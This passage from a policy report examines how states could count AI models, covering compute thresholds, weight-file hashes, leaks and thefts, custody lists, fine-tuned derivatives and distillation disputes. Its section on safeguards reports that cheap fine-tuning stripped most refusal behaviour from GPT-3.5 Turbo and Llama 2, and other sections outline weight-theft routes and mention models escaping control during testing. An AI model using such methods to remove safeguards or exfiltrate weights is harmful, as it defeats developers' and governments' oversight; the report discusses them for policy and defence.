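Much of the recent improvement in AI has come from training after the base run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts the weights towards the attempts that succeed. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to build R1 from a base model it had already trained. R1 was much better at mathematics than its predecessor, but it would not have changed a count of base models.

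Even light further training can matter. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports that institutions have quickly and materially changed what open-weight models could do, using fairly small datasets and far less than a third of the original compute. The post names no models and gives no measurements, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with what happened with R1.

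The registry's compute trigger would miss gains of this size. With a base run of 2×10^26 FLOP, a developer could spend about $53 million on reinforcement learning and stay below 20%. The EU's method catches somewhat more, because the European Commission counts training after the base run towards the 10^25 threshold. It also counts the compute used to generate private training data, including discarded data, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. Even so, a method that brings a large gain but uses little compute adds little to the total.

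Longer reasoning is even harder to count because it requires no training. A developer can often get a better answer by letting the same model work on a problem for an hour instead of a minute. The weights do not change, so the model would not count as new under any of the four rules in the example.

### Falling compute and distilled models

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. If the compute needed halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 1.25×10^25 in three years and would no longer be counted under a 10^26 threshold. For this reason, McKernon and colleagues accept that regulators would have to keep revising their thresholds.

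The Commission can adjust the EU's thresholds itself, through secondary legislation. Rival states would have to renegotiate theirs, and each change would favour one side. They could instead tie the threshold to the largest training run so far, for example by counting every run above a tenth of that size. But then each state's duties would depend on a figure that the other might prefer to keep secret.

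Distillation makes the problem worse. Under the Commission's method, a provider can leave out the parent model's compute when it estimates a distilled model's. The provider of the small model in the example could therefore report little more than 10^24 FLOP, even though the model learned from one that took over 2×10^26. The exclusion is reasonable for a regulator that already supervises the parent, but a state that distilled a foreign model would have no parent to declare, and its own run could be far too small to count.

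### Models that nobody has released

The registry would require an entry only before public deployment. McKernon and colleagues knew that a model could do harm earlier, if it escaped control during testing or someone stole its weights. They chose the later date because registering every experiment would burden developers and early entries would be less accurate. They thought governments should eventually look into the development stage as well.

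This gap is too large for states, because the model that most worries a rival may be one that an army or intelligence agency never intends to sell. The EU AI Act has a similar limit. Its notification duty can apply before training ends, but it covers only providers that put models on the European market, and the Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes. A declaration between states would need to be based on the training run, whether or not the developer releases the model.

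Even models sold openly are hard to list completely. The AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training data. In August 2026 the Irish research group AIAL reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that it had found 39 summaries and thought another 20 models lacked one. Later that month the EU's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The 20 are models and the 30 are companies, but both figures concern products that companies advertise, in a market where the regulator can impose fines.

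### Estimating compute from outside

An entry test in FLOP works only if someone can estimate the FLOP. The Commission's guidelines describe two methods. One is the approximation from parameters and tokens. The other multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed, and the average share of that speed they achieved.

An outsider may be able to estimate the number of chips from a building's power supply, but the last factor is much harder to see. Suppose 20,000 H100 chips, with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, run for 200 days:

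- At 25% of peak speed they perform about 8.5×10^25 FLOP, which is below a 10^26 threshold.
- At 50% they perform about 1.7×10^26 FLOP, which is well above it.

The outsider also has to know that the chips were training one model for all 200 days, not running experiments or serving customers. The other method is no easier for an outsider, since many developers keep the size of their models and datasets secret. McKernon and colleagues did not know how many active parameters some leading models had, and they set the active-parameter threshold at a level they thought was probably higher than any existing model's.

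Developers have better but still imperfect information. The Commission accepts an estimate if the provider believes it is accurate to within 30%. A provider could report 9×10^25 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.17×10^26, and so stay off a list that starts at 10^26.

A 30% margin of error is also wider than the 20% step that triggers a new entry in the registry. This matters less when one developer measures two versions in the same way, because most of the error affects both figures equally and hardly changes their ratio. If two states used different methods, the errors would not cancel in this way. The states would need to agree on a single method and let inspectors see the developers' own records of chip use, or else set the step well above 20%.

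## Counting weight files

A count of training runs misses a state that stole or bought a model somebody else trained. Counting weight files could cover that case, since anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, but the number of files depends mostly on how engineers arrange their storage.

### What is on disk

Developers usually split a large model's weights into pieces called *shards*, so that servers can load several at once and a failed download doesn't have to restart from the beginning. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which can be split into 28 shards of 5 gigabytes or 14 shards of 10 gigabytes. Either way, the complete set counts as one weight file.

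Developers also store the same model at different *precisions*, or numbers of bits per weight. Rounding the weights to fewer bits is called *quantisation*. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the model's size and the number of chips needed to hold it. Each version then needs a backup.

Suppose a developer stores one model at two precisions, at three sites, with a backup of everything at each site:

- 1 model × 2 precisions × 3 sites × 2 (a working copy and a backup) = 12 stored copies

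The number of files can change while the developer's model stays the same. A third precision would raise the total from 12 to 18, and dropping the backups would cut the original 12 to six. If each site also had 50 servers that kept the 8-bit version on their own drives to restart quickly, the original 12 would become 162.

### What a hash can identify

An inspector who opens one of these files also needs to know which model it contains, and the file's name is poor evidence. In 2026 somebody uploaded malware to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, under a name similar to an OpenAI model's and with a nearly identical description. It showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), though the attackers may have inflated the figure. One model can also have two names. Anthropic called the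 same unreleased model "Mythos" in one leaked draft announcement and "Capybara" in the other, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026).

A *cryptographic hash* is a far better label. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file gives the same hash on any computer, and nobody has yet found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights either. A state could therefore declare the hash of a secret model today and let an inspector check the file against it later.

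Hobbyists already use hashes in this way. *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI programmers, describes a members-only site that preserves copies of open-weight models in case the originals disappear. Its public catalogue had 33 entries, totalling about 936 gigabytes, and every entry's hashes and file sizes matched those of the originals on Hugging Face. The site also signs its catalogue, but the post warns that the key for checking the signature comes from the same site, so a forger who controlled the site could replace both. States would have the same problem unless they exchanged reference hashes in advance and each kept its own record.

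The hashes showed that the copies were exact but could not be used to count them, because identical copies all have the same hash.

Changing one bit of a 140-gigabyte file changes about half the bits of its hash, and the new hash looks unrelated to the old one. If the changed bit is the least significant in one weight, nobody using the model would notice a difference.

Quantisation changes nearly the whole file. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.508 and the 8-bit format uses whole numbers from −127 to 127. Each step is then worth 0.508 ÷ 127 = 0.004, and a weight of 0.1234 changes as follows:

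- 0.1234 ÷ 0.004 = 30.85, which the computer stores as 31
- 31 × 0.004 = 0.124 when the model runs

The error is 0.0006. Errors of this size largely cancel out across billions of weights, so the 8-bit model usually behaves almost exactly like the 16-bit one. But the two files have different hashes, so a list of hashes would show two apparently unrelated items.

The parties could agree to put the weights into a standard order and format before calculating the hash. This would stop a change in shard size from producing new hashes, but someone could still change the hash by deliberately altering the weights. Recognising altered weights requires testing the weights themselves or the model's behaviour.

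A match is therefore strong evidence that two files contain the same model, but a mismatch is only weak evidence that they contain different ones. This is enough for some purposes, such as confirming that the model one state tests is the one another state actually uses. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest doing this by running the model inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both states have approved, and checking that the code and weights are the same during testing and deployment. They doubt that existing AI chips could withstand a well-resourced state that wanted to cheat.

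### Leaks that nobody could undo

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan using BitTorrent, a system in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it on to others. Meta asked websites to remove copies and links, but this didn't affect the copies on private drives, and Meta never regained control of the weights. By the middle of March hobbyists were running a quantised version of the smallest model on laptops.

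In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" on Hugging Face. Other users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral AI's models. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a quantised version of an older Mistral model, which the company had trained from Meta's Llama 2. Only low-precision versions had leaked, but other users soon converted one of them back to 16 bits. The conversion could not restore the lost detail, but it created a larger file with a new hash.

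The clearest case of 2026 involves Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes two intrusions. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October and blamed a well-known criminal group seeking money. The second began on 23 October, when attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research machines. They used that access to reach the machines a day later.

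Fireworks at first said it had found no unauthorised access to customers' models. In an update on 9 November, it confirmed that intruders had reached "incomplete" model weights belonging to some customers, according to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, refers instead to "partially created" models and connects them with the first intrusion. The difference matters for a count because half the shards of a finished model may be useless without the other half, whereas a complete checkpoint from an unfinished training run may work quite well. None of the three reports names the models or says whether the intruders kept copies.

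Several other well-known incidents exposed something other than weights. In 2025 an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI accidentally published a key that let anyone send questions to at least 60 private models. The key still worked two months after a security firm warned the employee, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025). A company can end such access by cancelling the key, but it cannot cut off someone who has downloaded the weights.

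Anthropic has had three such incidents in 2026. The leak that revealed Mythos consisted of nearly 3,000 internal documents. Anthropic also accidentally published the source code for its programming tool, Claude Code. Users had made about a thousand copies by the time the forum post *The Claude Code Source Leak* discussed it, and the post's author believed that no weights had escaped. In October, intruders entered Anthropic's systems through another company's business software. Anthropic told the press that they reached only sales, personnel and IT systems, according to Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026).

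Such assurances come from companies that benefit from giving them. The public cases are also probably unrepresentative, since the LLaMA and miqu leaks became known only because someone posted the weights openly. An intelligence agency that stole a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might never find out.

### Fewer copies, better guarded

In 2024 the American research institute RAND published a study by Sella Nevo and colleagues on how to protect model weights. It described 38 ways of stealing them, including bribing staff, exploiting software flaws and breaking into buildings. It also set out five levels of security, matched to attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable states. Its main recommendations included keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and letting fewer people reach them. The number of copies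 is therefore a rough guide to how exposed a model is to theft, though it is a poor measure of what the model's owner can do.

One defence that has since come into use is a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025. At 1 megabit per second, the 14-minute transfer of Mistral Large 4 would take far longer:

- 8.4×10^12 bits ÷ 10^6 bits per second = 8.4×10^6 seconds, or about 97 days

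A thief who first quantised the weights to 4 bits would need about 49 days to send them out, which still gives the developer some time to notice. The limit on outgoing data does not stop an employee from walking out with a drive, and it is hard to apply at a site that has to send large amounts of other data.

Anthropic went further in late 2026. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it put off its next large training run by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of its weights. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay. The company had meanwhile found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems.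 That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the problems were, but it suggests that even a rich and cautious developer started with many weaknesses.

Scher and Thiergart cite the RAND study when discussing what strong security could achieve. They think that protecting weights very well, together with strong export controls on chips, might let the United States manage the most advanced AI through its own laws, at least for a while, without needing an international agreement. They also list protecting weights among the tasks governments would have to start early if they wanted an agreement.

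### Whose copy is it?

Even if every copy were known, the parties would have to decide which state declares each one. For example, the developer with 12 copies is based in state A and has two of its sites there and the third in a rented data centre in state B. A company in state C steals one copy and stores it on a server it rents in state B, so 13 copies now exist.

| Who declares a copy | State A | State B | State C | Who could know about the stolen copy |
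|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's state | 13 | 0 | 0 | State A, if the developer discovers the theft |
| The holder's state | 12 | 0 | 1 | State C, if the company tells it or it ordered the theft |
| The host server's state | 8 | 5 | 0 | State B, if the server's owner can see what is stored on it |

If all three states use the same rule, any of the rules gives the true total of 13. If each state chose the rule that gave it the lowest number, they would declare eight copies in total, all in A. If each chose the rule that gave it the highest number, they would declare 19.

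The developer's state is the easiest to identify, but it would be responsible for copies it cannot find or delete, and its total would rise if someone stole a copy. The case for making the holder's state responsible is the strongest, since the holder decides what to do with the weights, but a thief is the least likely to report honestly. The host's state can send police to the building where the weights are stored, but the building's owner may see only a customer's encrypted drive.

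Hosting companies also don't always keep their customers' data separate. Researchers at the security company Wiz broke into three AI hosting services, Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, in work they presented in 2024. One of them said they had reached "millions of confidential AI artifacts", including customers' models, according to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024). The services fixed the flaws, but before then an attacker could have copied any customer's weights without the developer doing anything wrong.

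Real cases are at least as complicated as the example. In the Fireworks breaches, the weights belonged to customers, Fireworks held them, and an outside cloud provider hosted at least some of the machines involved. In the miqu case, a French company built on an American model, a customer's employee leaked the result, and an American website hosted it where people in any country could download it.

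### Weights in American law

The United States has tried two ways of regulating weights directly. One was a reporting duty under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump later revoked. Companies developing the most capable models had to tell the federal government about their training plans and safety tests, who owned and who possessed the weights, and how the weights were protected. The order distinguished ownership from possession, which allowed for the developer and the holder being different organisations, but it did not require companies to report how many copies existed.

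The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, treated model weights as an export. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models to much of the world, with exceptions for firms based in the United States and close allies. The rule covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, except those whose weights were already public. The Commerce Department withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*).

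A year later, in June 2026, the department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to treat its newest models as export-controlled. Dodge and Hochberg call the wording very vague and say it was unclear whether the controls covered the models themselves, their use, or both. Anthropic responded by withdrawing its Mythos and Fable models from public release. Dodge and Hochberg state that an Anthropic AI model drafted most of their passage on these events, which they then edited. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, also reports that the US government had Fable 5 pulled that month.

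The two readings would lead to different declarations. If a government controls the weights, copying them to a data centre abroad is an export even if nobody there ever uses them, so the government needs to know where the copies are. If it controls use, it needs to know who the customers are, because a foreign customer's question to a server in Virginia may be an export even though the weights never move. Withdrawing a model from release stops the public from using it but does not by itself delete any weight files.

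### Listing holders and sites

States could list who holds each model's weights, and where, instead of counting files. Each entry would name a model, an organisation with permission to hold its weights, the site where it keeps them, and the hashes of the versions stored there. Before the theft, the developer with 12 copies would have listed one model, one holder and three sites. Another backup at one of those sites would not change the list, but a fourth site would need a new entry and perhaps advance notice to the other parties.

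A site is a better unit than a file by most of the tests that apply to declarations. Each site has an address, so the parties can agree where one ends and the next begins. Opening another properly secured site takes money and time. An inspector can visit, compare the hashes, look at the access records and check the limit on outgoing data. For monitoring how a model is used, Scher and Thiergart similarly recommend strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and close monitoring of the building. They also warn that most of the methods they survey need years of further research.

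The list would have to cover only the most capable models. A company like Fireworks, with thousands of customers and many small models, could not report every change, and few governments would want to read the reports.

A more serious drawback is that thieves could use a list of sites to find the weights. A state could reduce this risk by handing over only a hash of each entry, with random characters added to the entry before hashing so that nobody could guess its contents. The state would reveal an entry when an inspector was about to visit, and the hash would prove that the entry had not been changed.

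Dodge and Hochberg reject the whole approach. They argue, much as CNAS did, that AI is too general-purpose to count and cap like a weapon, and that a model can go from legal work to preparing a cyberattack "with no inspectable change in inventory". This is a good objection to using any inventory to measure intentions, but a custody list is only meant to show who could use the model. They also expect China to cheat on any agreement while the United States complies. The list offers little protection against such cheating, because inspectors cannot show that it is complete.

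A stocktake of weight files would not reveal a theft, because copying a model leaves the original unchanged and every listed file would still be in place with the correct hash. Plutonium is easier to check, since removing some from a store leaves less behind and careful measurement may reveal the loss. Any evidence that a model was stolen would be in the network records and access logs, so inspectors would do better to spend their time on those than on the files.

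The parties would also need a rule for what happens after a leak. Even a perfect list of the researchers Meta had approved for LLaMA would have been almost useless for tracking who had the model after its weights leaked in March 2023. A sensible rule would keep the entry but mark the custody as lost, so that other states stopped relying on it. A government might hesitate to report a leak, since it would be admitting a security failure and telling its rivals that they could find the weights elsewhere.

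## Counting fine-tuned derivatives

Anyone who holds a model's weights can alter them as well as copy them, and the altered version may behave quite differently from the original. A declaration that lists only base models omits these versions, including some that might worry a rival. But listing every derivative is impractical, since a hobbyist can make one in an afternoon and public websites already host hundreds of thousands.

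### Five ways to make a derivative

*Full fine-tuning* adjusts every weight in a model. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 4.2×10^19 FLOP (6 × 7×10^10 × 10^8), which is 29 chip-hours, or $58, under the earlier cost assumptions. Memory is a bigger obstacle than compute because a common training method stores several extra numbers for each weight. It uses about 16 bytes per parameter in all, so the job needs at least 14 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

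An *adapter* needs much less memory. The best-known kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on for each large grid of weights. For a grid of 8,192 by 8,192:

- Original grid: 8,192 × 8,192 ≈ 67 million weights
- Add-on: two strips of 8,192 × 16, or about 262,000 weights

Multiplying the two strips together gives a full-size grid of corrections, which is added to the original grid. The strips are only 0.4% of the grid's size, so an adapter for the whole model takes up roughly half a gigabyte, compared with 140 for the model itself. An adapter does nothing without its base model. A ministry with one base model and 50 adapters could truthfully declare 1, 50 or 51 models.

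*Compression* makes a model smaller, usually by quantisation and sometimes by removing weights that contribute little. It takes minutes or hours. At 4 bits per weight, the same model shrinks to 35 gigabytes and fits on one chip instead of two.

*Merging* combines the weights of several models, most simply by averaging them, so weights of 0.30 and 0.50 become 0.40. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), a study of how well a model's ancestry predicts its performance, also calls this "souping". The original models need the same internal layout and usually a common ancestor, or the average is useless. An ordinary computer can often merge models in minutes, with no training.

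*Distillation* can cost anything from a few dollars to many millions, depending on how many answers the maker collects from the original model (the "teacher") and how large the new model (the "student") is. The student can differ from the teacher in size and layout.

| Method | New set of weights? | New capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Yes | Often, in the field of the training data |
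| Adapter | A small add-on, unless someone folds it into the base | Often, as with full fine-tuning |
| Compression | Yes | Rarely, but the model runs on fewer chips |
| Merging | Yes | Sometimes, by combining the parents' skills |
| Distillation | Yes, with none copied from the teacher | Often, because the student picks up some of the teacher's skills |

Counting only derivatives with a new capability would be more useful than counting sets of weights, but somebody would have to test each derivative to see whether it has one.

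### Three million records

Hugging Face is the best place to see how many derivatives people make. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) found 2,942,466 public model records there. Users created about 100,000 of them in 2022 and more than 1.1 million in 2025. Records don't correspond exactly to models, since one record may hold a single adapter and another may hold the same model at six levels of compression.

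Most of these pages do not identify a parent. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 29.6% of 1.9 million models had a tag naming the model they came from. *TensorDex* (2026) found that only 25.8% of 2.75 million repositories carried any information about their family in March 2026. Even among the most downloaded fifth, more than half had none. Some of the untagged models are originals, but others are derivatives whose makers didn't name the parent. The tags are also unreliable, because users often copy them from other pages.

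With such records, the size of a family depends heavily on who is counting. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, claimed more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives in August 2026. A Hugging Face report published the same week, quoted by Constellation Research, gave 151,448. Alibaba may have included other websites or used a looser definition. The definition alone can make a large difference. In March, Hugging Face (2026) had counted more than 113,000 models in the family, or more than 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag.

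Whichever total is right, Qwen leads by a wide margin. The August report counts 4.7 times as many derivatives of Qwen as of Meta's Llama. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) more strictly counted only derivatives that named a parent on its list of about 1,500 language models and had more than five downloads, and it excluded versions merely converted to run on personal computers. By this rule, Qwen accounted for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026 and Llama for 11%, down from Llama's peak of 44% in August 2024. Excluding conversions matters because the site had 28,531 conversions of Qwen models in one popular format, only 54 of them published by Qwen's own developers, according to the AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report.

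### Uploads and models in use

Few of these uploads have many users. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used Hugging Face's full download history and counted at most one download per user per day. Of 1.88 million models, the 851,000 with at least 200 downloads accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.

Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks, which came to 2,875 different models, and found that these accounted for 49.6% of downloads. Hugging Face's March report gives the same percentage for only 200 models, so it probably misdescribes their sample.

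Download counts measure use only roughly. A company can download a model once and run it on thousands of chips, while an automated software test may download a model every day without anyone using it. Longpre and colleagues give the example of OPT-125M, a small model that one popular program downloads whenever its developers test the program.

Lambert and Brand also looked at OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, and ranked the ten most used open models each month. In January 2026 DeepSeek's models handled 31.1% of the text that these ten processed. Meta's share was zero, although Llama still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives. DeepSeek's most used models are very large, which makes them expensive to fine-tune, while a small Llama model is convenient to experiment on. Longpre and colleagues think OpenRouter's customers are too unusual to represent the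 whole market, but Lambert and Brand find that its figures broadly match the download data. Either way, a family can have many derivatives and little use, so a rival government would learn very little from a count of derivatives about which models matter.

### What open release does to a national list

When a developer releases a model's weights, the developer's government can no longer list the model's derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One IBM model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, and only two of its 18 direct children had descendants of their own. The longest lines ran to nearly 40 generations. These figures cover only relationships that somebody recorded on a public site. If a ministry downloads a model and fine-tunes it on its own computers,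 the site has no record of the new model. Hugging Face lists the freedom to do this among the reasons governments want open models.

In principle a developer could use its licence to make people report their derivatives, but the requirement would probably disappear after a generation or two, as other licence terms have. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 parents and children and found a different licence in 15% of cases, with most changes going from restrictive terms to looser ones. For example, Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to pass on the licence too. When the licence on a Gemma derivative changed, it most often became one of two common licences with no such condition.

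Open release also causes double counting. If 50 states each declare every model they hold, one open model adds 50 to the world total, and it is just as available to a state that declares nothing. A joint list would handle this better. The parties could record each important open base model once, presume that every state has it, and use national declarations for models that are not public. They would still need a rule for a secret derivative of a public model.

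The nationality of a derivative is often unclear too. Lambert and Brand assign each model to the country where its publisher is headquartered. That works for Alibaba or Meta, but according to Hugging Face, about half of all downloads are of models published by individuals or by groups with no clear location.

Merged models can have parents from two countries, for instance if an American and a Chinese company each fine-tune the same base model and a third party averages their weights. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) avoids counting such models several times by keeping only the most downloaded parent. This rule is sensible for research, but in a declaration a model could change nationality when one parent overtook the other in downloads. It would be more stable to record both parents and have the state where the models were merged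 declare the result.

Distillation can also produce a model with origins in two countries. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek started with the weights of a Llama model from Meta, an American company, and trained it on answers from its own R1 model.

### Where lawmakers drew the line

Legislators have tried to separate important modifications from trivial ones by setting a compute threshold. The European Commission's guidelines presume that a company has changed a model significantly, and so becomes the provider of a new one, if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances. If the company does not know how much compute the original took, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models,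 according to the law firm Freshfields. Orrick says that a company that crosses the threshold takes on duties only for its modification.

California's legislature chose a fixed threshold for fine-tuned models in SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a post by thezvi, records that an earlier draft used a relative threshold of 25% of the original compute. The later text, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, applied to "covered models", defined as those that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations would have produced a new covered model if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

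According to the law firm Foley (2024), copies fine-tuned with less compute than that, or altered by other means, would have counted as "covered model derivatives". The bill would have barred developers from releasing a covered model or a derivative if there was an unreasonable risk of it causing critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting, among other things, that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

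The two lines almost coincide for a model at the bottom of the bill's range, but they move apart for larger models:

| Compute for the original model | EU line for a new model | SB 1047 line for a new model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.3×10^24 | None, because the bill would not have covered the original |
| Just over 10^26 FLOP | 3.3×10^25 | 3×10^25 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 3.3×10^26 | 3×10^25 |

Suppose a government agency takes a model that was trained with slightly more than 10^26 FLOP and spends 10^24 FLOP on fine-tuning it:

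- 10^24 ÷ 10^26 = 1% of the original compute
- The EU line is about 33 times higher.
- The SB 1047 line is 30 times higher.

Neither rule would treat the result as a new model, although the agency has spent about $1.4 million on computing and could have trained the model on a lot of specialised data. If the original is a foreign open-weight model, the agency would have nothing to declare under either rule.

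The rules also miss derivatives that involve little or no training, such as merged models, because merging takes too little compute to reach either threshold. JD Supra's *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047* notes that the bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a trained model's weights by exposing it to more data. A student model trained from scratch would therefore not have counted as a fine-tuned version of its teacher. If regulators judged each modification separately, three companies in a row could each add 30% of the original compute, and none of the results would count as a new model.

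These gaps matter less to a regulator than to a rival state. The EU rule decides which company has to do the paperwork, and the Commission was right to spare thousands of small firms. But the threshold was never meant to show when a model had become more dangerous, and states would be unwise to use it that way.

### What a small change can do

Some very small changes have had large effects. In early 2025 researchers at Stanford and other institutions fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on just 1,000 questions, with worked answers from Google's Gemini. They called the result s1. On a 30-question American mathematics competition, the number of correct answers rose from 8 to 15, and to 17 when the researchers made the model reason for longer. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips:

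- 16 chips × 26 minutes ≈ 7 chip-hours, or about $14
- 7 × 3,600 × 4×10^14 ≈ 10^19 FLOP

Alibaba says it trained this generation of Qwen on up to 18 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.5×10^24 FLOP for the original model. The fine-tuning therefore used about three millionths of the original compute, which is less than 1/100,000 of the EU threshold.

Thirty questions is a short test, though, and this kind of training works unusually well for mathematics. The thousand examples probably taught the model to use knowledge it already had, and so little data is unlikely to teach a model a field it had barely seen. Hugging Face claims more broadly that fine-tuning often narrows the gap between small models and the best ones quickly, at least on particular tasks, but its report includes no measurements of this.

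The evidence on safeguards is stronger. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, removed most of its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened it somewhat. The same year Simon Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 chat model with LoRA, using one chip and a budget under $200. The altered model refused only about 1% of harmful requests and performed about as well as before on general tests.

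Both experiments used models that are now old, and developers have since looked for safeguards that survive fine-tuning. But making a model stop refusing is much easier than teaching it something new, and anyone with the weights can keep trying. States would be prudent to assume that an open-weight model has no safeguards.

A type rule could take account of this by giving each derivative the rating of its most capable known parent. The parties would base that rating on tests of the parent with its safeguards removed. A small fine-tune would need no entry of its own unless tests showed that it could do something dangerous that its parent could not. The agency that put 10^24 FLOP into a foreign model would have to declare that it held a derivative of that type, however little compute it had used. This rule would keep the list short, but it depends on knowing the parent, and the parties may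 disagree about which model that is in cases of distillation.

### The distillation allegations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms of service and its ban on users in certain regions. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. If those figures are right, DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges.

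The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with all three companies and can see its own customers' accounts but not its rivals' training data. From these records it can tell that somebody asked the questions, and perhaps who it was, but not how much the answers improved another model. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that leading developers routinely use on their own models, but objects to the false accounts and the lack of permission. Lichtenberg (2026) therefore placed the accusation within a long-running argument about the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

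OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek answered later that year, during the peer review of its R1 paper for the journal *Nature*. Its researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the base model had trained on web pages, some of which contained text written by other AI systems. That reply concerns R1 and does not address the exchanges Anthropic described a year later. But it points to a difficulty, because a model can learn from a rival's output even if its developer did not intend to copy anything.

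Even distillation on this scale would hardly register in a count based on compute. If each of 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, and a developer trained a model with 32 billion active parameters on all of them once:

- 16 million × 2,000 = 3.2×10^10 tokens
- 6 × 3.2×10^10 × 3.2×10^10 ≈ 6×10^21 FLOP, or about $8,500 of computing

This is less than a ten-thousandth of 10^26 FLOP. A list of who holds Claude's weights would not change either, since the weights never left Anthropic's computers. The United States might call the resulting model a derivative of Claude while China declared it an original. Inspectors could not resolve that dispute by comparing the two weight files, because the new model contains no weights copied from Claude.

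## Tests that show whether one model descends from another

A type rule for derivatives gives each model the rating of its most capable parent, so states need a way to establish parentage when an owner denies it or doesn't know. Any fine-tuning completely changes a model's file hash, so comparing hashes can't show descent. Researchers have developed statistical tests that compare either two models' weights or only their answers. Comparing weights gives the strongest evidence but requires the most disclosure.

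### Two random starts

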